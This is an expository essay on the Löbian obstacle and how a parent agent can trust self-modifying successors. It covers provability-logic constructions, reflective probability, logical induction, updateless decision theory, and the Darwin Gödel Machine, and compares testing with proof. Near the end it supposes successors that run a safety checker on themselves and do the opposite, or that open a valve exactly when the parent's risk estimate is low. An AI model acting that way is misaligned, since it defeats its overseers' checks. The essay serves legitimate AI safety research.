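2. Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, by its axiom for 0 = 1. So Tₙ is inconsistent.
3. This works for every n, so S is true.

PA can carry out these steps itself, so it proves "if PA proves S, then S". By Löb's rule PA proves S, and PA proves only true sentences about the natural numbers.

The essay *Naturalistic trust among AIs* has a parable about this kind of trust. A mathematician claims to have proved a theorem because his advisor proved it. Her proof relied on her own advisor's, and the chain of advisors goes back infinitely, so nobody proved the theorem directly.

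The collapse doesn't depend on the details of the axioms. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, attribute the general result to Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay. If a program can list a sequence of consistent extensions of PA, then PA does not prove that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. Programs can still list sequences in which every theory does prove the next one consistent, and all the theories can even be sound.

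### Herreshoff's condition

Herreshoff achieved this by putting a condition on each axiom. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. Tₙ is now PA plus, for every φ, the axiom:

ψ(n) → (if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).

If ZF is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, PA can prove ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on by checking each number. So Tₙ proves the whole soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, and a parent that reasons in Tₙ can approve a successor that reasons in Tₙ₊₁. But PA does not prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that statement is Con(ZF). Step 2 of the collapse needs the condition to hold for an arbitrary n, so PA cannot carry it out.

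To show that the new theories are consistent, we first work inside ZF.

1. Suppose ZF is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code of a proof of a contradiction in it.
2. PA can check that ψ(n) is false. The extra axioms of Tₙ then say nothing, and Tₙ proves the same theorems as PA.
3. Tₙ₋₁ therefore amounts to PA plus the soundness schema for PA. Tₙ₋₂ amounts to PA plus the soundness schema for that theory, and so on up to T₀. ZF proves that all of these are consistent, because their axioms are true of the natural numbers.
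4. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". Equivalently, it proves "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".

Now suppose, reasoning outside ZF, that T₀ is inconsistent. Its inconsistency is then a true Σ1 statement, so ZF proves it and therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF is then inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. The later theories are then also consistent. If T₁ were inconsistent, T₀ would prove both that T₁ is consistent and that T₁ is inconsistent. Łełyk and Walsh use this argument for a very similar sequence due to Albert Visser.

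The condition keeps the theories consistent, but every Tₙ proves that the condition fails for some number, and so that ZF is inconsistent. Let R be the sentence "every Tₙ refutes Con(ZF)", and suppose PA proves R. Then Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ refutes Con(ZF). If we add Con(ZF) to Tₙ, ψ(n) holds, so the soundness schema applies and whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. Con(ZF) is then false, which is a contradiction, so Tₙ alone refutes Con(ZF). This holds for every n, so R follows. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's rule it proves R.

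An agent can act on this falsehood. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in ZF and closes the valve when it finds one. T₀ proves that this program will close the valve, so a parent that wants the valve closed could approve it. The program would search forever, and the valve would stay open.

### How much trust a sound sequence allows

*An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) describes a version that avoids this, which Fallenstein developed with Paul Christiano. Tₙ is PA plus a single axiom, "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent", where ψ now refers to ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice. The four steps and the argument outside them again show that every theory is consistent, assuming ZFC is. Each theory's extra axiom is therefore true, so the theories are sound.

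These theories support less trust than Herreshoff's. PA proves that a consistent extension of PA has no false Π1 theorems, so Tₙ proves that every Π1 theorem of Tₙ₊₁ is true. This is enough when the goal G is "the valve never opens", because "if the successor takes action b, then G" is then also a Π1 sentence, and the parent can prove the trust statement it needs.

Each theory in this sequence is a little weaker than the one before. Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves, and also that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ does not prove. But no theory in the sequence is weaker than PA. Logicians often measure a theory's strength by an ordinal. Fallenstein points out that these ordinals never increase along the sequence, and since they cannot decrease forever, they are constant from some point on. He conjectured that they all equal PA's.

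Some goals are not Π1 sentences. "The valve eventually closes" is Σ1, and "every request eventually gets an answer" is Π2, which means it has the form "for every x there is a y that passes this bounded test". A theory is 1-consistent if it is consistent with every true Π1 sentence. For theories with a modest amount of induction, this is equivalent to proving no false Σ1 sentence, and to proving no false Π2 sentence. Łełyk and Walsh cite a theorem of Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh that a program can list an endless sequence of 1-consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is 1-consistent. Each theory can therefore prove that the next one's conclusions about valves closing and requests getting answers are true. The theorem guarantees that these theories contain a fragment of PA, but not that they contain all of it.

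Pakhomov and Walsh also proved that sound sequences cannot go one level further. A theory is 2-consistent if it is consistent with every true Π2 sentence. No program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. A short argument shows why:

1. Suppose there is such a sequence, and let π be the sentence "each theory in this sequence proves that the next is 2-consistent". This is a true Π2 sentence, because it says that for every n there is a certain proof.
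2. T₀ is 2-consistent, so T₀ + π is consistent.
3. T₀ + π proves that T₁ is 2-consistent, and π also covers the theories after T₁. So T₀ + π proves that a sequence of this kind exists, namely the one that starts at T₁.
4. The existence of such a sequence therefore implies that we can consistently assume one exists. A theory that made this assumption would prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, and no such sequence exists.

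With 1-consistency the argument breaks at step 2, because a 1-consistent theory need not be consistent with a true Π2 sentence like π.

The full soundness schema for a theory implies that the theory is 2-consistent. So if a program can list an endless sequence of theories, and each theory proves that whatever the next one proves is true, the theories cannot all be sound. The falsehood in Herreshoff's sequence therefore does not come from choosing ZF for the condition. Łełyk and Walsh construct sequences for 2-consistency and beyond, but no program can list them, and an agent's designers would need a program to tell each successor which theory to use. Łełyk and Walsh add that the known sequences generally depend on self-reference or ad hoc tricks, and that it may be impossible to build one from natural theories alone.

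### A constant of unknown value

Fallenstein's other construction, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same theory. The theory, Tκ, is PA with a new constant κ. The constant stands for a natural number, but no axiom says which. For every formula φ, which may mention κ, there is an axiom:

If κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

Each act of trust therefore lowers κ by one. When φ is 0 = 1, which doesn't contain κ, the axiom implies that if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem because Tκ does not prove that κ > 0.

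We can prove by induction that the axioms are true of the natural numbers whatever value κ has.

- If κ is 0, every new axiom is true because its condition κ > 0 is false.
- Suppose all the axioms are true when κ is m. Then everything Tκ proves is true when κ is m. Now let κ be m + 1. If Tκ proves φ, then φ is true with m in place of κ, and m is κ − 1. So the new axioms are true when κ is m + 1.

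The induction works because "Tκ proves φ" is a claim about strings of symbols. Inside φ, κ is just a symbol, so its value has no effect on what Tκ proves.

Suppose that agents A, B and C act at steps 0, 1 and 2. Each acts once, and its action may be to start the next agent. Let Safe(t) mean that the valve stays shut through step t. An agent at step s takes an action only if it proves in Tκ that the action implies Safe(s + κ). If it finds no such proof, it stops, and the valve stays shut.

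B considers starting C, so it has to prove that this implies Safe(1 + κ).

- If κ is 0, B only has to show Safe(1), which it can check directly.
- If κ > 0, B reads C's program and sees that C will act only on a proof that its action implies Safe(2 + κ). B lowers κ by one and concludes that C's action implies Safe(2 + κ − 1), which is Safe(1 + κ).

A is considering whether to start B, so it tries to prove Safe(κ). If κ = 0, A can check Safe(0). If κ > 0, B acts only on a proof of Safe(1 + κ), and lowering κ by one turns this into Safe(κ). C could approve a fourth agent in the same way, and so on indefinitely. The trust lowers κ by one at each generation, but each successor also starts one step later, so the changes cancel out. No agent has to predict which action its successor will choose.

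A has proved that starting B is safe for κ steps. But A cannot prove that κ is greater than 0, and if κ is 0, the guarantee covers no time beyond the present. A also cannot generalize from κ to every number, because κ appears in the axioms and so is not an arbitrary variable.

From outside, we can see that Tκ's theorems are true for every value of κ. So if Tκ proves that starting B implies Safe(κ), then starting B implies Safe(0), Safe(1), Safe(2) and so on, which means the valve never opens. A cannot draw this conclusion, because it would have to prove that Tκ's theorems are true for every κ, and by Löb's rule it cannot.

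The method suits goals that we can check one step at a time, but it works less well for goals like "the valve eventually closes". Suppose the successor acts on a proof that if κ > 0, its action closes the valve. After lowering κ, the parent learns only that the action closes the valve if κ > 1. With another generation, the condition becomes κ > 2. A designer can allow for ten generations by starting with a weak enough condition, but not for an endless chain. This limit also prevents the procrastination paradox, in which each agent leaves a button for its successor to press and none ever presses it.

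Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not offer either of their constructions as a realistic set of beliefs for an agent. For Tκ, it is unclear what κ would represent in the agent's picture of the world. Fallenstein and Kumar did extend the method beyond arithmetic, to higher-order logic.

### Replacing truth with assertibility

Weaver avoids proving that the successor's conclusions are true. He has the parent prove only that they are assertible, meaning that they have a perfect rational justification. Write ■φ for "φ is assertible". He adds this symbol to a theory S that contains PA, with rules that include these:

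- If φ, then ■φ. Weaver calls this rule capture.
- If ■(φ → ψ) and ■φ, then ■ψ.
- If φ(n) is assertible for every particular n, then "φ(n) for every n" is assertible.
- Every basic axiom of the enlarged theory is assertible.

He leaves out the reverse of capture, "if ■φ, then φ". Adopting this rule would mean trusting every justification, including those that rely on the rule itself. He also drops the law of excluded middle, "φ or not φ", for sentences that contain ■.

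Together these two omissions keep the liar paradox from causing a contradiction. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L is true, capture makes it assertible, which contradicts L. So the theory proves that L is false. Adding the reverse of capture, "if ■L, then L", would cause a contradiction, because with "not L" it gives "not ■L", which is equivalent to L.

The enlarged theory proves that everything it proves is assertible. The proof is the usual line-by-line argument with "assertible" in place of "true". It needs no truth definition, because assertibility is weaker than truth.

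All the rules for assertibility still hold if we call every sentence assertible, including 0 = 1, so the theory can never prove that a sentence is not assertible. The reassurance comes from outside the theory, where Weaver proves that if S is sound, the enlarged theory proves no false sentence of arithmetic and never proves that such a sentence is assertible.

The designer then changes the rule for acting so that whenever φ licenses an action, ■φ does too. This works well for a successor that only thinks. If it reports a proof of φ, the parent concludes ■φ and may act without checking the proof. The new rule also handles cases that were beyond Weaver's simpler rule, which let "φ is provable" license whatever φ does. If the parent proves that every case of a general statement is provable, it can conclude that the general statement is assertible. If it proves "φ is true or φ is provable" without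 knowing which, it can conclude ■φ, because both imply ■φ.

Approving a successor that acts requires more, because the parent must approve all the successor's future decisions at once. From the successor's proof that an action achieves G, the parent can conclude only ■G. The parent's own parent could conclude only ■■G, and so on. Weaver therefore adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, with the axiom κₙ = κₙ₊₁ + 1 for each n. The nth agent may act if it proves that its action implies G with κₙ copies of ■ in front.

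The parent's proof has three steps:

1. The successor acts only if the theory proves that its action implies G with κ₂ copies of ■. By the line-by-line argument, this implication is assertible.
2. If the successor takes the action, capture makes it assertible that it does.
3. So G with κ₂ copies of ■ is itself assertible. This adds one copy, which makes κ₁.

The parent must also prove that the successor will take some action.

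No sequence of ordinary numbers decreases forever, so no choice of values for the constants satisfies all the new axioms together. Weaver points out that the enlarged theory is still consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many axioms. He then assumes that versions of his theorems hold for it. But the one that protects against false conclusions cannot hold:

1. For each n, the theory proves κ₁ > n from finitely many of the new axioms, and it also proves that it can do this for every n.
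2. Everything the theory proves is assertible, so "κ₁ > n" is assertible for every n. By the rule for general statements, "κ₁ is greater than every number" is assertible.
3. The theory refutes that sentence, because κ₁ is not greater than itself. So 0 = 1 is assertible, and therefore so is everything else.

The theory then proves G with κ₁ copies of ■ for any goal G, so every action passes the test, including one that jams the valve open. A designer can avoid this by using a finite list of constants, but that limits the length of the chain. Weaver called his construction nonstandard and doubted that the problem, as currently posed, has a standard solution.

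### Logics of belief that avoid Löb's theorem

The 2024 paper *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* instead changes the derivability conditions and proposes two logics for an agent's knowledge and belief. In both, whatever the agent knows is true, and it never believes a contradiction. Both logics omit the counterpart of internal necessitation, so an agent that believes φ need not believe that it believes φ. This blocks the usual derivation of Löb's theorem.

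The main logic adds a rule that an agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it doesn't know φ. The other logic weakens the rule, so that an agent believes φ only if it does not know that it doesn't know φ.

We can test whether these logics could describe a proof-based agent by reading "the agent believes φ" as "the agent's theory T proves φ" and supposing that T proves every theorem of the logic. One of those theorems is that the agent doesn't believe a contradiction, so T proves Con(T). By Pudlák's theorem, if T interprets Q in the usual way and a program can list T's theorems, then T is inconsistent.

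Dropping internal necessitation does not change this. Q probably lacks that condition too, and it still obeys Löb's rule.

Someone outside T can consistently say that T proves no contradiction. But both logics keep the rule of necessitation, under which the agent knows, and so believes, every theorem of the logic. Making T's consistency a theorem of either logic therefore puts it back inside the agent's own theory.

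The belief part fits some Rosser-style versions of provability, but these do not let a parent prove the trust statement for a successor that acts on ordinary proofs.

The rules for knowledge have a worse problem. The paper argues that any logic for humanlike agents must allow self-referential sentences, so let L be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know L".

1. If the agent knows L, then L is true, so the agent does not know L. Therefore it does not know L.
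2. That is what L says, so the logic proves L.
3. By necessitation, the agent knows L, which contradicts step 1.

This is a version of a paradox that Richard Montague and David Kaplan described in 1960. It uses only necessitation and the assumption that whatever is known is true, both of which the proposed logics keep. The paper proves its logics sound for ordinary models of knowledge and belief, but those models don't guarantee that a sentence like L exists. Adding such sentences makes both logics inconsistent.

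Another option the paper mentions is to keep Löb's theorem and give up the assumption that knowledge is true. Löb's theorem can even be useful, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each do better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose two copies of a program play it, and each cooperates if it can prove in PA that the other will. Let C be the sentence "both cooperate". PA proves "if C is provable, then C", so by Löb's theorem PA proves C, and both programs cooperate.

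### Which design meets the original aims?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a parent to approve successors it designed, and they wanted these approvals to continue without end. They also wanted the successors' theories to stay above some fixed level of strength. In the table, "trust" means what a parent can prove about its successor's conclusions.

| Design | Parent and successor share a theory? | Endless chain? | Trust | Main cost |
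|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herreshoff's sequence | No, but every theory contains PA | Yes | All conclusions are true | Every theory proves that ZF is inconsistent |
| Fallenstein's sound sequence | No, but every theory contains PA | Yes | Π1 conclusions are true | It does not cover "eventually" goals |
| Parametric polymorphism | Yes | Yes | Actions are safe for κ steps | The parent cannot prove that κ is above 0 |
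| Weaver, for a successor that thinks | Yes | Not applicable | Conclusions are assertible | The designer must change the rule for acting |
| Weaver, for a successor that acts | Yes | Only in form | None, because every action passes the test | The theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible |
| Löb-safe logics | Intended | No | None | The logics are inconsistent with self-reference |

Parametric polymorphism comes closest to the goal, because the parent and successor can run the same program in the same sound theory. Fallenstein's sequence is easier to interpret, since its theories are about ordinary numbers and the parent's guarantee has no unknown limit. However, its agents must keep track of their generation number, and PA cannot prove that every generation will be able to approve the next.

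In both designs, the designer has to accept an assumption that the agent cannot prove, though most mathematicians would accept it. Fallenstein's sequence requires assuming that ZFC is consistent. Parametric polymorphism requires assuming that Tκ is sound for every value of κ, which follows by induction if PA's axioms are true.

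## Do the limits reach agents that reason by probability or by testing?

Undecidability limits every agent that is a computer program, however it judges its successors. The Löbian obstacle, which stops a proof-based agent from proving that its successor's proofs are trustworthy, limits only agents that require such a proof before they act. Agents that act on probabilities or test results avoid it, but they give up the guarantee a proof would provide.

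### Probabilities that refer to themselves

A parent agent that approves a successor because it is probably safe still has to reason about probabilities, including its own, so self-reference causes problems here too. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to avoid most of them. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) summarizes their result as showing that a language can contain its own "subjective probability" function, even though Tarski showed that it cannot contain its own truth predicate.

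Suppose a function P assigns a probability to every sentence of a language that has a symbol for P, so that sentences can mention their own probabilities. P is coherent if models can be given weights, summing to 1, such that P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true. Ideally, P would also assign probability 1 to every true statement about its own values. The sentence W, "P gives W a probability below 30%", shows that no coherent P can do this.

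1. Suppose P(W) is below 30%. Then P is certain of this. But this is what W says, so P(W) is 100%, which is a contradiction.
2. Suppose P(W) is above 30%. Then P is certain of this too, and so certain that W is false. P(W) is then 0, which is another contradiction.
3. So P(W) is exactly 30%. If P were certain of that, it would again be certain that W is false, and P(W) would be 0.

Christiano and colleagues drop only the demand for exactness. They require that if P(φ) lies strictly between two fractions, then P assigns 100% probability to the statement that it does. P therefore assigns 100% to P(W) being between 29.9% and 30.1%, or in any narrower range around 30%, but not to P(W) being exactly 30%. It assigns 30% to P(W) being a tiny bit lower than 30%, and 70% to P(W) being 30% or a tiny bit higher. This gives W a probability of 30%, as step 3 requires.

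*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* sketches the proof that such a P exists. The proof pairs each coherent function with the set of all coherent functions that correctly describe its values to within any margin. A fixed-point theorem shows that some function belongs to its own set, so it describes its own values correctly. The proof does not show how to compute this function.

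P also can't assign probability 1 to the general claim that it describes itself correctly, since that would lead to a contradiction. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that P can't even assign positive probability to the conjunction of its own coherence and a reflection principle stated inside the system. As with Gödel's second theorem, we can see from outside that the system has a good property, but this can't be asserted within the system.

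In the example, for every ordinary number n, P gives probability 1 to the statement that P(W) is within 1/n of 30%. Yet in models with 30% of the total weight, P(W) is below 30%. The gap in those models is smaller than every 1/n, so 1 divided by the gap is an infinitely large number, one larger than every ordinary number. Such numbers play a role like that of the extra objects a and b in the model of Q. According to *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, every P of this kind gives all its weight to models that contain them. A parent that used P would have trouble with a claim like "this program never opens the valve", because "never" would also cover infinitely late steps that no real program reaches.

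Christiano and colleagues did not claim to have removed the Löbian obstacle. They had no computable version of P and no worked example of an agent using it to approve a successor.

### Why certainty is still too much

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. But replacing "true" with "has probability 1" is not enough to avoid the theorem.

*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) discusses the principle that every sentence a theory S proves has probability 1. The principle resembles the soundness schema but looks safer, because a sentence with probability 1 need not be true, so one might hope that a theory could prove it about itself.

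Suppose T proves the principle, and also proves that 0 = 1 has probability 0. By the principle, if T proved 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 would have probability 1. T can rule that out, so T proves that it does not prove 0 = 1, which is Con(T). By Gödel's second theorem, T is then inconsistent. We can add the principle for S to S, but the resulting theory is stronger than S and can't prove the principle about its own proofs. To trust its own reasoning, an agent has to accept less than certainty about all its conclusions at once.

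### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm, which a computer could in principle run, that assigns probabilities to sentences every day and revises them as a slow theorem prover finds more proofs. It can give a high probability to a sentence that fits a pattern of provable sentences long before a proof of that sentence is found.

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. If a share in φ costs 40 cents and a share in "not φ" costs 50, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and will receive $1 whether φ is true or false. A trader here is a program that runs in polynomial time, and it exploits the market if its possible gains over time are unlimited but its possible losses are limited. A logical inductor is a sequence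 of prices that no trader can exploit. The algorithm that computes these prices simulates more and more traders and sets each day's prices so that they can gain almost nothing.

Traders must adjust their orders continuously as prices change, because otherwise there might be no stable price. For example, if a trader bought a sentence like W at any price below 30 cents and sold it at any other price, the market could not settle on a price.

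To reason about programs and about itself, a logical inductor needs a base theory that can represent computable functions. Q already can, so the theorems on self-trust hold for an inductor whose only axioms are Q's.

Such an inductor can become confident about theories much stronger than its own. Garrabrant and colleagues show this for any consistent theory whose axioms a program can recognise. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to the theory having no contradiction within f(n) symbols approaches 100%. An inductor based on Q can therefore come to trust PA or ZFC for proofs of any length that f can reach, whereas a proof-based parent needs a theory much stronger than Q to prove Q consistent. The inductor's confidence comes from repeatedly failing to find contradictions. It does not presume consistency, because it also comes to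 doubt inconsistent theories in good time, even if their shortest contradictions are very long.

But if PA is the base theory, the probability of Con(PA), which covers proofs of every length, approaches neither 0 nor 100%. The same difference appears with the harmless program h, which searches for a PA-proof that h never opens the valve and opens the valve if it finds one. The probability on day n that h opens the valve within f(n) steps approaches 0, but the probability that h ever opens it does not, because PA can't prove that h never will.

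Given a sentence like W for each day, the inductor's probabilities approach 30%. Christiano and colleagues' P assigns the same value, but the inductor is an actual algorithm.

The self-trust theorem comes closest to the trust statement that a proof-based parent lacks. Under this theorem, an inductor expects its later self to be confident for good reasons. Its present probability for φ, conditional on its later giving φ a probability above 95%, is at least about 95%, with an error that shrinks to zero as the days pass.

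The theorem makes an exception for paradoxes. Let φ be the sentence "on the later day, φ will have a probability below 50%". If the later probability turns out to be 50% or more, φ is false, so the present inductor should not defer to its later self. The theorem would be false with the sharp condition "above 50%", so Garrabrant and colleagues use a condition that takes effect gradually around 50%.

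### What a parent agent still lacks

A logical inductor does not choose actions or decide which questions to think about first. A parent would need a separate rule for turning the inductor's probabilities into approvals. To compare actions, the parent would also have to consider what would happen if it took an action that it will not take. For an agent whose choice is the output of a known program, this means reasoning from an assumption that contradicts a mathematical fact. Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that the inductor's probabilities are sensible in such cases.

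The self-trust theorem also concerns only the inductor's own later probabilities, not those of a different program. A parent could learn how reliable another program's announcements are from its track record, but a new successor does not have one.

Timing may be the most serious gap. The theorems describe what happens in the long run, and nobody can compute how long that takes. If we changed a logical inductor's probabilities on any finite number of days, it would still be a logical inductor. So the theorems don't guarantee that a parent's judgement of a particular successor on a particular day is any good. Being right eventually is of little use if approving the wrong successor ends the experiment.

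Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge the algorithm's "abysmal runtime" and do not intend it for practical use. They compare it to an ideal theory of prediction that no computer can run but that has inspired practical methods.

### Agents that maximise expected utility

Demski and colleagues ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would leave itself unmodified. They say one agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify the other agent, it would not prefer to do so. The two agents can be the same program at different times.

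Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it is in. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money. But before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so a UDT agent pays. Because it already does what it would have committed to, it has less reason to rewrite itself.

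One version, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy, which fixes an action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that payoffs depend on what the agent does and not on how its code works. Any policy that includes self-modification then has the same value as one that produces the same outward behaviour without it, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. This is easy to prove, but we learn little about trust from it, because the agent has worked out every later choice in advance, which the Vingean principle does not allow.

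UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, so it has to rely on choices it has not yet worked out. It can also fail to coordinate with itself, which would give it a reason to rewrite itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and does not remember the first press when it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other press is red with a probability above two thirds, pressing red looks better, although two green presses would pay more.

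The simplest theorem for UDT 1.0 assumes that such problems don't arise. Demski and colleagues consider this unsatisfying, because the agent then trusts itself only by assuming that its decisions are good. In their main theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision procedure. Suppose the agent could rewire itself today so that it presses green tomorrow.

1. Rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire and then pressing green tomorrow anyway. This is a detailed version of the fairness assumption.
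2. That is worth no more than the best pair of actions, one for today that changes no code and one for tomorrow.
3. The agent expects at least as much if it knows tomorrow's action only by the description "the one that belongs to the best pair". Demski and colleagues call this assumption faith in joint argmax.
4. The agent is certain that its ordinary procedure will pick that action tomorrow. This combines an assumption about coordination with the assumption that the agent knows what procedure it follows.

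So some ordinary action today is at least as good as rewiring. The agent concludes this without knowing which button it will press tomorrow.

Step 3 makes a strong assumption, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. This comes close to violating the Vingean principle. The theorem also covers only modifications that change a single future choice and do not force further modifications, so it does not cover the endless chain of successors that Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism allows. It shows only that no modification looks better by the agent's own probabilities and goals, so an agent with mistaken beliefs or harmful goals would be just as willing to keep them.

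The natural next step is to combine UDT with logical induction, but this raises two problems. First, UDT relies on what the agent would have chosen at the start, when a logical inductor's probabilities can be almost anything. Second, UDT needs probabilities for what the agent might come to believe, but a sentence that lists all of an inductor's beliefs is too long for the inductor to have assigned it a probability yet. Demski and colleagues sketch an extension by Sam Eisenstat that deals with the second problem, and conjecture that a few more conditions would yield a better theorem.

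Demski has nevertheless lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough, and that probabilistic solutions look less suspicious than the constructions that get around Löb's theorem. He also thinks expected utility better describes how agents behave. He would have researchers prove safety properties of the whole system rather than have an agent prove every action safe. They would also show that those properties persist under reasonable assumptions and check what happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

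His approach therefore has the designers do the proof instead of the agent. They can use any mathematics they trust, so the Löbian obstacle does not stop them, but they can prove things only about a design they understand.

### From proof to benchmark scores

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, rewrites itself only after its proof searcher proves that the rewrite increases expected utility. The rewrite may change any part of the machine, including the proof searcher. The machine faces undecidability as well as the Löbian obstacle, because it cannot prove the benefit of some useful rewrites. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no one had found a feasible way to implement a program that rewrites itself until powerful agents based on language models appeared.

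The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) keeps the self-rewriting and replaces the proof with tests. In each round it selects parents from an archive of coding agents, and each parent edits its own code to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agents on coding benchmarks, adds some to the archive and discards the rest. Because the archive holds a varied collection and not just the current best agent, a change that helps only after several further changes may survive.

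Coding benchmarks suit this purpose because editing an agent's code is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at the benchmark may also get better at improving agents. But the scores do not measure safety, and a new agent could score higher than the previous one while being more dangerous.

The agents cannot change the process that maintains the archive and selects parents. This fixed outer process resembles the small trusted checker in Amin's system, but it relies on test results instead of proofs.

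Several later systems build on the idea. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. This criterion is closer to what Schmidhuber wanted, because the value of a rewrite depends partly on the later rewrites it makes possible. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) has agents share experience as they improve. Hyperagents (2026) makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too, so less of the system stays fixed.

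AI agents already write parts of their own replacements in these research systems, some of them while they work. Live-SWE-Agent, for example, changes its own tools as it fixes software. None of these systems requires a formal proof before adopting a change. But formal proof is used to approve narrower changes, such as Milawa's new proof checkers, where the designers can state exactly what the replacement must preserve.

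### How many tests would replace a proof?

Yudkowsky argued for proof on the grounds that small risks add up over many self-modifications. We can estimate how much testing it would take to meet his standard.

Suppose a designer wants at most a 1% chance of disaster over 1,000 modifications. If every modification carries the same risk, that risk must be at most about 1 in 100,000. When n independent tests produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Each modification therefore needs about 300,000 tests without a failure, and all 1,000 need about 300 million. For a million modifications, the total is about 300 trillion. A proof that every permitted modification preserves the safety property could cover them all at once.

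The tests must also resemble the situations the agent will meet, and the agent must not have been selected for passing them. Suppose a worthless agent has a 50% chance of passing each of ten tests. It passes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts, so a search through 1,000 such agents has a 62% chance of finding at least one that passes them all. Systems that generate many candidates and keep the best therefore need fresh tests for the final decision.

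The risk need not stay constant. If the first modification has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 1 in 500, however many modifications follow. This could happen if each agent were much better than its parent at checking successors. But the designer would need evidence that the risk was halving, and the number of tests needed to show this would double with each modification.

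Designers can also undo mistakes. The Darwin Gödel Machine can return to an older agent in its archive if a newer line turns out badly. This works for failures that the designers notice in time and can reverse, but not for a successor that causes irreversible harm or interferes with the archive.

Designers could also keep the top level of the learning process fixed and let only the rest improve, which avoids asking an agent to approve changes to its own foundations. Demski objected that designers who do not understand the algorithm a system has learned cannot rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement.

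A proof about the code also adds little if most of the risk comes from errors in the agent's model of its hardware and surroundings. The case for proof is strongest when the chain of modifications is long, a single failure is irreversible, and the designers can state the safety property precisely. Current research systems make far fewer modifications than the agents imagined in the argument, and nobody has stated a property like "does no harm" precisely enough to prove it of a capable agent.

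### What no program can predict

The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't have to prove that its successors' reasoning is sound, so it doesn't need the trust statement. Undecidability still limits it, because a successor can run any safety checker on itself and do the opposite of the verdict.

An agent that uses probabilities instead of verdicts still goes wrong, but in a different way. Suppose a parent reasons by logical induction and considers one proposed successor a day. Each successor would calculate the parent's estimate of the risk that it will open the valve, and open the valve exactly when that estimate is below 1%. These successors behave like W, with 1% in place of 30%. The parent's estimates approach 1%, and over the long run the proportion of successors that would open the valve keeps returning to about 1%, so the estimates are accurate on average.

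Now suppose the parent approves a successor exactly when its estimate is below 1%. It then approves only the successors that open the valve. Its estimates are good on average but wrong for every successor it approves.

The parent can do better by approving successors at random, with a probability that falls gradually as the estimated risk rises from 0.5% to 1.5%. The theorems about accuracy cover this rule because it changes continuously with the estimate. Under this rule, the proportion of approved successors that open the valve also keeps returning to about 1%, provided that the successors cannot predict the random choice, but the parent still cannot tell which of them will open it.

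A probabilistic reasoner cannot avoid these limits by getting all of arithmetic right. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers probability functions that give every true sentence of arithmetic a probability of 1 and every false one a probability of 0, but allow uncertainty about other matters. If a formula of arithmetic defined such a function, even approximately, it would also define arithmetical truth, because the true sentences would be those with a probability above one half. Tarski's theorem rules this out. Since arithmetic can define every computable function, no program can compute such probabilities either.

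### What testing can and cannot establish

Each test covers a finite run, so passing any number of tests does not imply that a successor will never open the valve.

A program that counts to 10³⁰ and then opens the valve would take about 30 trillion years to do so at a billion steps per second. It therefore passes every feasible test, as the harmless program h does. But someone who reads the code can see at once that the program will open the valve, and PA can prove it. A short proof can thus reveal some dangers that feasible testing cannot. For h, neither testing nor a proof in PA can settle whether the valve will open.

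Testing is more useful where nobody can describe the harm formally, as with messages that persuade a person to open the valve. Experiments with people can measure how often a successor's messages do this. Tests can also reveal faults in the hardware or in the formal model that a proof relies on.

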